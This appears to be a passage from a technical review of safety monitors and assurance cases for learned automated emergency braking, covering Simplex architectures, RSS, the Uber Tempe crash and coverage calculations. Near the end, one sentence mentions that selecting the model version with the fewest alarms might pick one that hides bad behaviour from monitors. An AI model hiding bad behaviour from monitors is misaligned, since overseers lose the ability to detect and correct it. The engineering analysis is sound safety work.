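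While the car drives, the safety layer checks each obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found but the learned layer has not reported. It brakes if the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, given how fast the obstacle could accelerate.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces, so they counted no misses. This is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicles in successive scans, and the algorithm's designers made the final judgements.

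They then ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned layer's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which is its most important gap for an emergency brake. The safety layer may well brake for a pedestrian who walks into the road, but there is no proof that it will do so in time.

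The proof also requires the lidar beams to return from the obstacle, which smoke or a highly transparent surface can prevent. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. In the simulation, this requirement excludes any obstacle closer than 3.9 m, unless the car has additional sensors mounted lower. A person lying on the road may be too low for the 0.75 m limit.

After separating obstacles from the ground, Depth Clustering filters out noise and groups the points into objects. The proof covers only the separation, so it doesn't rule out a filter removing a real obstacle.

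Finally, the safety layer corrects only one kind of error. If the learned layer reports an obstacle and then steers towards it, the safety layer does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than causing a collision with other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot determine which is worse.

The design also brakes too often. The bound guarantees that the algorithm detects real obstacles, but no similar bound limits false detections. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it can treat a vehicle parked beside the car's path as a threat, and its only response is to stop. The proof therefore covers only part of a requirement like SMIRK's, which is to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent. Unnecessary braking has to be assessed by testing.

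### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce this unnecessary braking without giving up the guarantee. They let information pass in both directions between the two layers. The link from the safety layer to the learned layer works as follows:

1. The learned layer proposes an action, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The safety layer checks the action against its constraints, such as the position of an obstacle. If the action satisfies them, the car carries it out.
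3. If not, the safety layer converts the constraints into a form that the learned layer can use and requests a new action.
4. The safety layer checks the new action, and the car carries it out if it passes.
5. If it fails, the safety layer uses its own verified action, which is to brake.

When a check fails, Perception Simplex immediately applies the emergency brakes. The new procedure first lets the car try to steer around the obstacle.

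The proof that the chosen action is always safe considers the three places it can come from. The original and the recomputed action have both passed the check, and the third is safe by assumption. The proof therefore depends on these assumptions:

- The check never passes an unsafe action, although it may reject a safe one.
- The car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that action always leads to another such state.
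- The safety layer operates within the conditions for which engineers verified it.

If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car at 70 km/h, the second assumption fails, because no action is certain to be safe. The proof also treats the car's state as fixed while the learned layer recomputes. In the tests of Perception Simplex, one stage of Apollo's perception took up to 0.13 s, during which a car at the maximum safe speed travels 2.3 m. A designer would have to include the distance travelled during this delay in the stopping distance.

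#### When the safety layer may use learned outputs

The second link passes learned outputs to the safety layer, a practice safety engineers usually forbid. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output comes from a function that is independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Their example is lane detection, which the safety layer uses to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for those in an adjacent lane, and ignore those further to the side.

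They prohibit the safety layer from using outputs from earlier stages that feed the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, because a fault there could make both the learned detector and the safety layer miss the same obstacle. They also prohibit outputs from later stages, such as the planner, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car's decision unsafe, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe decision is then:

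| What has failed | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The new design preserves the guarantee in the first row. The extra risk in the last row depends on the probabilities. Bansal and colleagues describe it as marginal, but if f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the risk when both fail rises from 10% to about 51%.

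How often both fail together therefore matters a great deal. The researchers take the lanes and the obstacles from a single driving model, TransFuser++, which uses the same camera and lidar data for both. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could affect both outputs, even though neither feeds into the other. The researchers' definition of independence does not exclude such a common cause.

#### The measured gains

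The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each of two situations. They made the learned layer drive as if the obstacle were not there:

| | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane link only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs that reached the destination | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
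| Average time of those runs | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane, so every stop there was unnecessary. The lane link prevented most of these stops, but the car still took almost 50% longer than it did without a safety layer.

TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints, so the researchers tested the other link in a different simulator with a different planner. The car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. They report no runs of the same planner without the link, so it is difficult to say how much the link contributed. They have not yet tested both links together.

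All the obstacles were stationary, and the lane rule could endanger pedestrians. Someone crossing the road is in the next lane shortly before entering the car's lane, and at that point the safety layer would only release the accelerator.

### Rule-based driving checks

To deal with moving traffic, a safety layer needs assumptions about how other road users behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

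The first rule leads to a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2a_min) − v_f²/(2a_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at a_max while the rear car accelerates at a_acc for its whole response time ρ. After that, the rear car brakes at a_min or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

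When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must begin what RSS calls the proper response. Once the response time is over, it must brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The distance leaves just enough room for the rear car to do this without hitting the front one, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for this case and for cars driving towards each other.

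Suppose both cars drive at 70 km/h, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 39 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 62 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such extreme assumptions prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

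A Simplex monitor could use the minimum distance as its switching condition and the proper response as its safe action. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that these responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the positions and speeds of other road users are correct. If the monitor gets them from a network that has missed a pedestrian, it will not respond to that pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this separately by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object.

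RSS also offers little protection against false braking. Its first rule makes the driver behind responsible for keeping enough distance, but a driver who follows too closely can still be injured when the car in front brakes unnecessarily.

### Choosing a fallback action

A factory machine can usually stop whenever a monitor raises an alarm, but for an emergency brake, stopping is both the fallback action and one of the two hazards. Doing nothing is also unsafe, since a doubtful detection that SMIRK's monitor rejects may be a real person.

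The possible actions differ in how early they must start and in how much harm they do if the alarm is false. The times below are for a car at 70 km/h and a stationary obstacle, and they leave out delays in the sensors and brakes:

| Fallback action | Latest start to avoid a collision | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 8 m/s² | 1.2 s before impact (24 m) | The car behind may hit the car |
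| Partial braking at 3 m/s² | 3.2 s (63 m) | The car slows, and the driver can override it |
| Releasing the accelerator, assumed to slow the car at 1 m/s² | 9.7 s (189 m) | The car slows slightly |
| Warning a driver who brakes fully after 1.5 s | 2.7 s (53 m) | The driver may learn to ignore warnings |
| Switching the function off | Before the danger arises | The car loses its protection |

A warning needs more than twice as much time as full braking, even if the driver reacts quickly. If the driver took the 3 s that Pai allows for a pilot, the warning would have to come 4.2 s before impact, which is before SMIRK checks the camera image.

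Switching off emergency braking makes sense in lasting conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, as long as the driver knows it is off. In the last few seconds before a collision, switching it off has the same effect as missing the obstacle.

The choice should also depend on what the monitor has found. A lidar measurement of an obstacle 24 m ahead is a good reason for full braking. An out-of-distribution detector detects only that the image is unusual, which hardly justifies an emergency stop but might justify a warning or a small reduction in speed.

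Partial braking can also give the system more time to check a doubtful alarm. Suppose a car at 70 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² for a second while it confirms the obstacle, and then brakes fully. It stops 35 m after the first alarm, compared with 43 m for a car that keeps its speed during that second. If the alarm turns out to be false, the first car has lost only about 11 km/h. The Tesla slowdowns that NHTSA investigated were larger, and the agency identified no collisions in those cases.

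### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

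| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The system places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It places a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking |
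| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the pedestrian's classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the system could brake at up to 7 m/s². Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of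 an impact.

Removing the suppression alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited the car's braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when it recognised the emergency. The police determined that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph even if the brakes had acted at once. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, which would have raised the impact speed to over 30 mph.

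The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before. Without any reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to move out of its way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the result is probably optimistic.

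That left the operator as the only effective fallback. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. She looked up about 1 second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

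Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the fatal crashes that motivated Perception Simplex, but their safety layer might not have braked there. Uber's system tracked an object at the pedestrian's position until the impact, and Perception Simplex skips obstacles that the learned layer has already reported. The pedestrian was also moving, and the car was travelling faster than the 64 km/h limit calculated for the simulated lidar. An emergency brake that acts on its own measurements, whether or not the learned layer has reported the obstacle, would have suited this failure better.

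Uber afterwards removed the suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the system brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay enabled. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

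## How much a monitor adds to the safety argument

To claim credit for a safety layer such as Volvo's emergency brake in an assurance case, a developer has to show how many accidents it prevents. The usual measure is the monitor's coverage, which is the share of dangerous situations left unresolved by the monitored system that the monitor detects and averts.

### An attractive calculation

Coverage leads to a simple formula:

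accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Suppose the learned system gets into 100 dangerous situations in 100,000 trips, and the monitor prevents an accident in 95% of them. The car then has 5 accidents in 100,000 trips.

The formula is attractive because it requires far less testing. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this accident rate directly takes about 60,000 trips without an accident. Testing the two factors separately takes only 3,000 trips without a dangerous situation for the first and about 60 staged dangerous situations without a miss for the second. The 5% doubts about the two factors add up, so the combined confidence is 90% instead of 95%. The developer could also retrain the network often, because each new version would need only a new estimate of the first factor.

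*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory, because a monitor's coverage depends on the system it monitors. Suppose retraining cuts dangerous situations from 100 to 40 per 100,000 trips, but the monitor's coverage falls from 95% to 80%. Accidents then rise from 5 to 8 per 100,000 trips, even though the learned system has improved. A developer who assumed that coverage was still 95% would have expected 2.

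Coverage can fall like this even if nobody touches the monitor. In this invented breakdown, the monitor averts every collision with a stopped car but only half of those with pedestrians who step out close ahead:

| Per 100,000 trips | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations with stopped cars | 90 | 24 |
| Dangerous situations with pedestrians | 10 | 16 |
| Coverage | 95% | 80% |
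| Accidents | 5 | 8 |

The extra accidents come from the six new pedestrian cases, not from the fall in coverage itself. If the pedestrian cases had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen to 85%, but accidents would have stayed at 5.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show in general that an improvement is certain not to make the combination worse only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Retraining a neural network gives no such guarantee, since it can change the output for any image. The safety gain that Guerin and colleagues measure has the same limitation, because it comes from comparing one particular system with and without its monitor.

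Developers often measure coverage, the share of failures a monitor catches, by inserting artificial failures, as Bansal and colleagues did when they deleted a vehicle from the learned layer's output. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic rays, because engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind. For design faults, they warn that coverage of inserted failures may be unrelated to coverage of real ones. Deleting a vehicle simulates a complete miss on an ordinary road, but a real detector may miss vehicles mainly in spray or glare, when the monitor is also least reliable.

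### A simulated test of the problem

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network, trained by trial and error, drove the car by turning sensor data directly into driving commands. The researchers saved copies of the network at five stages of training. The monitor, which had no learned parts, compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast objects ahead were approaching, and triggered emergency braking if one came within the braking distance.

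Each of the five versions drove the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Without the monitor, a trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers then replayed the recorded driving commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last 2 s before a crash. They counted earlier alarms as false and ignored them, because braking early would have changed the trip and the car might never have met the same hazard. At the top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m in 2 s, more than twice the distance it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Coverage is the number of crashes the monitor prevented, divided by the number that happened without it.

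| Traffic | Measure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
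| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| More vehicles | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| More of both | Crashes per km, no monitor | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
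| | Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

The stage 5 network had the fewest crashes without the monitor, 26% to 42% fewer than stage 2. But when both networks ran with the monitor, stage 5 crashed 4% to 18% more often than stage 2, depending on the level of traffic. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored crash rate was 0.154 per km at stage 2 and 0.174 at stage 5. Combining the stage 5 network's unmonitored crash rate with the monitor coverage measured at stage 2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39% too low.

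Each version drove 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip, so chance alone could shift a coverage figure by three or four percentage points, much less than the fall from 76% to 57%. The 4% rise in crashes in the lightest traffic could well be due to chance, but crashes also rose at the other levels.

The monitored car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1, so training helped overall. But the car was safer still at stage 2, and a developer who tested only the network would have concluded that training should continue past that stage.

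The experiment has serious limits. The researchers ignored the monitor's false alarms, so it could prevent crashes but never cause them. It raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, or one every 10 to 25 s on average at ten steps a second. In real traffic, some of the braking triggered by these alarms would lead to rear-end collisions. The researchers also counted a scrape against a fence the same as a pedestrian hit at full speed. They studied only one training run. Even the best version crashed about once every 3.5 km in the lightest traffic.

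Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming it is common in real cars. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a mature driving system since. Until someone does, a developer can't assume the effect is rare, and has to test the network and the monitor together after each change to the network.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the network on the monitor's alarms would make the effect worse, because the network might learn to avoid exactly the situations the monitor handles well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly notes that developers of general-purpose AI models who choose the version with the fewest alarms might accidentally select one that hides bad behaviour better. It expects this effect to be minor.

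### When the monitor may be perfect

Coverage is an average over many kinds of failure, so it changes when the mix of failures changes. A perfect monitor, meaning one that averts every dangerous situation, would have the same coverage whatever the mix. An assessor cannot be certain that a monitor is perfect but may be able to estimate the probability that it is. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out how much such a probability adds to the safety argument.

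The idea goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and may fail in at most one of 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems. Some emergencies are harder to handle than others, so when one system fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the simple system differently. They call it perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran, and use the probability that it is imperfect:

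probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that the complex system fails in a given emergency, and p_B is the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same in every emergency. It therefore gives no information about whether the complex system will fail in this one, and engineers can multiply the two probabilities.

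If the complex system fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, both fail in at most one emergency in 100,000.

This would make the attractive calculation valid for a monitored learned component, because the probability that the monitor is imperfect doesn't depend on which mistakes the network makes. After retraining, the developer would need a new estimate only for the network.

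The condition is hard to meet because a single dangerous failure in testing proves that the monitor is imperfect, which makes p_B, the probability of imperfection, equal to 1. The lidar monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment failed to prevent at least 24% of the crashes, so it does not lower the bound.

A claim of perfection needs an extremely simple design, a mathematical proof, or preferably both. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), for example, prove in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that in their formal model a car with a neural network controller on a highway never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip. A developer would still have to show that the model matches the road. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing such values. Zhao,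 Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

A proof also covers only the property that the monitor checks, which may be a poor sign of danger. When an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled in 1997, it rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor, working as specified, treated any roll rate above that limit as faulty data and triggered an automatic reset. The pilots lost their main displays while they were trying to recover.

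Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well the property matches the real danger varies from case to case, so engineers must measure the match as a reliability. For an emergency brake, this brings back much of the original problem. A program can perfectly detect that a lidar point lies within the braking distance, but in some situations an endangered pedestrian may not produce such a point. Retraining can also change which situations the network leaves to the monitor.

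False alarms need a separate bound, because only the monitor can cause them:

false alarm rate ≤ false alarm rate of an imperfect monitor × probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect

When a false alarm can do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of the monitor being imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million. About one in 1,000 is enough if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. Emergency braking is a difficult case because false alarms can cause collisions.

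### Common causes of failure

The product p_A × p_B covers only failures that the two systems do not share. Littlewood and Rushby add the probability C of a fault that defeats both:

probability that both fail ≤ C + p_A × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000, the total in the earlier example doubles to 2 in 100,000. Better components then help very little. If p_A and p_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends against claiming a value of C below 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby use a similar term for monitored systems, to cover shared parts such as sensors, but are more optimistic that good design can make it small.

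A camera-based monitor can fail together with a camera-based detector when dirt covers the lens. A separate sensor avoids this shared cause of failure, but it has to work where the first one fails. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart with a lidar monitor for the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. After the testers moved the obstacle, the cart braked, but much later than it should have, according to its data log. The blind-spot problem had not appeared in the fully virtual simulator.

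Weather can impair two different sensors at once. Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters. The learned detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in rain, and the monitor averts the resulting danger 99% of the time in dry weather but only 80% of the time in rain. Over all encounters, the miss rate averages 0.19% and the monitor's coverage averages 97.1%, which leaves 2.9% uncovered. Multiplying 0.19% by 2.9% gives about 5.5 accidents in 100,000 encounters, but the true figure is about 21 because more than half of the misses occur in rain, where the monitor is weakest. Popov and Strigini warn against averaging coverage in this way because the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

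Training data can be a common cause of failure if the monitor is also a neural network. Two networks trained without examples of people in wheelchairs may both fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair, even if different teams built the networks.

Shared assumptions are harder to find because they do not appear in a wiring diagram. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one rated healthier. That computer calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarm only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken assumption about when a control computer is healthy.

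The overview of the golf-cart project, also by Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends that developers never assume that failures are independent and measure the correlation between them where possible. For an emergency brake, this means recording how often the monitor misses obstacles that the network has also missed, instead of testing the monitor on obstacles in general.

### The claims a monitor needs

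A monitor enters the assurance case as a set of claims. The *Safety Case Templates* by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have separate claims for the learned sensor, the monitor and the fallback action, and another to justify that the three together make the system safe. For an emergency brake, the claims about the monitor could look like this:

| Subject | Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
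|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor detects the dangers that the current network leaves | Joint tests of both | The developer measured coverage with an older network |
| Timing | The alarm comes early enough for the fallback action to work | Longest computing time on the car's own hardware | The check takes longer in heavy traffic |
| Reaction | The fallback action prevents the collision or makes it less severe | Braking tests on dry and wet roads | Another system sends a conflicting command |
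| False alarms | Unnecessary braking is rare and mild enough | Long drives without real dangers | The cars behind follow too closely |
| Combination | The network and the monitor rarely fail together | Analysis of common causes; measured correlation | Both rely on the same sensor or assumption |

These claims can conflict. The golf cart came to a complete stop after a single braking signal, even if the signal was wrong, so its developers proposed waiting for several signals in a row. At ten signals a second, waiting for two more signals takes 0.2 s. A car at 70 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, and the timing claim has to allow for this.

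Each claim also has to match what the monitor measures. One method described in the templates changes the input slightly and checks whether the network's answer changes. If it does, that is a good reason to distrust the answer, but a stable answer is less reassuring because a network can give the same wrong answer for every version of an unfamiliar object.

A learned monitor needs its own assurance case, with requirements, training data and verification like those of the network it checks, because it can cause failures itself. SMIRK's autoencoder, for example, caused 94% of the misses within 50 m. The templates exclude machine learning from the monitor because the monitor needs more assurance than the sensor it checks, and a learned monitor may be impossible to verify.

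Under the templates, a developer who still needs a learned monitor can either use only algorithms that engineers can verify or claim that the monitor is reliable instead of correct. A reliability claim is easier to support, but Littlewood and Rushby's bound then no longer applies, so the developer again has to test the network and the monitor together.

Some monitors also depend directly on the network's parameters. The templates describe a network trained to output its own confidence, and a monitor that raises an alarm when that confidence falls below a threshold. The developer has to set this threshold again whenever the network changes, which may be impractical for a system with frequent updates.

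## Revising the assurance case after release

A released car can come to differ from its assurance case when its network is retrained, when roads and road users change, when owners use their vehicles in new ways, or when some assumptions turn out to be false.

### Why a case goes out of date

*Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* (Land Line, 2026) describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks by Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. The radar software did not save its settings correctly and fell back on a default mounting position too far to the left, so the truck could brake for a slow or stationary object in the left lane. Any safety argument for such a brake has to assume that the software uses the radar's true position, and here that assumption was false. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault, or about six trucks, but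 it already had eight warranty claims and eight reports.

A change in the surroundings can make the assurance case incomplete even if the car stays the same. SMIRK's design domain includes only pedestrians who move at less than 15 km/h. If people start riding electric scooters along a rural road where the car operates, the case no longer covers everyone the car will meet.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a slower process called practical drift, in which operators gradually use up safety margins. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so operators let a camera-guided aircraft stray further from the centre line before a backup takes over. Nothing bad happens, so they loosen another limit. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but raises the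 risk.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), mentions a traditional objection to revising a case in this way, which is that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. The objection is fair for the Paccar software, which was wrong from the start, but it does not fit the scooters, because their argument may have been sound on the day of release.

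### From a claim to an indicator

A dynamic assurance case is one that the developer keeps checking against data from operation. The work forms a loop:

1. Choose a claim or assumption that could become false.
2. Attach a measurable quantity and a threshold to it.
3. Measure the quantity in operation.
4. Decide whether the claim still holds.
5. If it does not, restrict, repair or withdraw the function, revise the case and start again.

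A safety performance indicator consists of a measured quantity and its threshold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use such indicators. Denney and Pai add the exposure, the amount of operation over which the developer measures the quantity. Without it, a limit of two failures could mean two in ten runs or two in 10,000.

Hawkins and Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, analyse the safety argument to find claims worth monitoring. For each claim, they ask how events in operation could challenge it and what evidence would support the challenge. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a large case has too many claims to measure them all, and that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit.

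Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Lagging indicators alone are not sufficient under UL 4600.

When an indicator exceeds its limit, engineers look for the cause. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow. Its indicator is the share of snowfall that the truck fails to detect. If this share is too high, the engineers may find that they set the limit wrongly and recalibrate it. Or they may find that the truck is driving in snow it cannot handle, in which case they have to change the sensors or the design domain and revise the argument to match. Loba and colleagues expect many recalibrations in the early phase of commercial use. That is realistic,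 but recalibration also gives a developer an easy way to dismiss a breach, so somebody outside the team should probably approve each new limit.

The indicators can be inadequate. Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for signs of this, such as an accident with no earlier indicator breach, or new breaches that occur before engineers have finished analysing the old ones.

### When a breach is only chance

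Denney and Pai give the example of a taxiing aircraft whose neural network estimates its position from camera images. A backup must disconnect the network when the estimate goes wrong, and it failed in 8 of 32 tests before release. Their indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi runs. They then suppose that operators delay the backup to save time on the runway and four failures occur in ten runs.

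Adding the new runs to the old tests lowers the backup's estimated success rate from 75% to 71%. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. Together, these changes make the calculated probability of running off the side of the runway 1.49 times as high. If operators also delay the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 15 times the original figure and exceeds the target. Counting accidents alone would not reveal this increase if no aircraft had yet left the runway.

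The indicator is much too sensitive. A backup that still failed in a quarter of runs, as it did in the tests, would exceed the limit of two failures in 47% of samples of ten runs, and would fail four or more times in 22% of them. The four failures are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. But if the delay did change the backup, the 32 old tests no longer describe it, and mixing them with the new runs hides part of the deterioration. The new runs alone give a success rate of 60%.

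### What the main proposals change

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) introduced the idea of linking operational monitoring to changes in the argument in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Later proposals differ mostly in what they update and how fast.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, 2020) proposes an architecture for systems with learned components. It includes assessing risk during operation, for example during a single taxi run. Denney and Pai later calculate risk between missions and track it over the life of a whole fleet. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the assurance case to the software that ground operators already use to supervise a remote vehicle.

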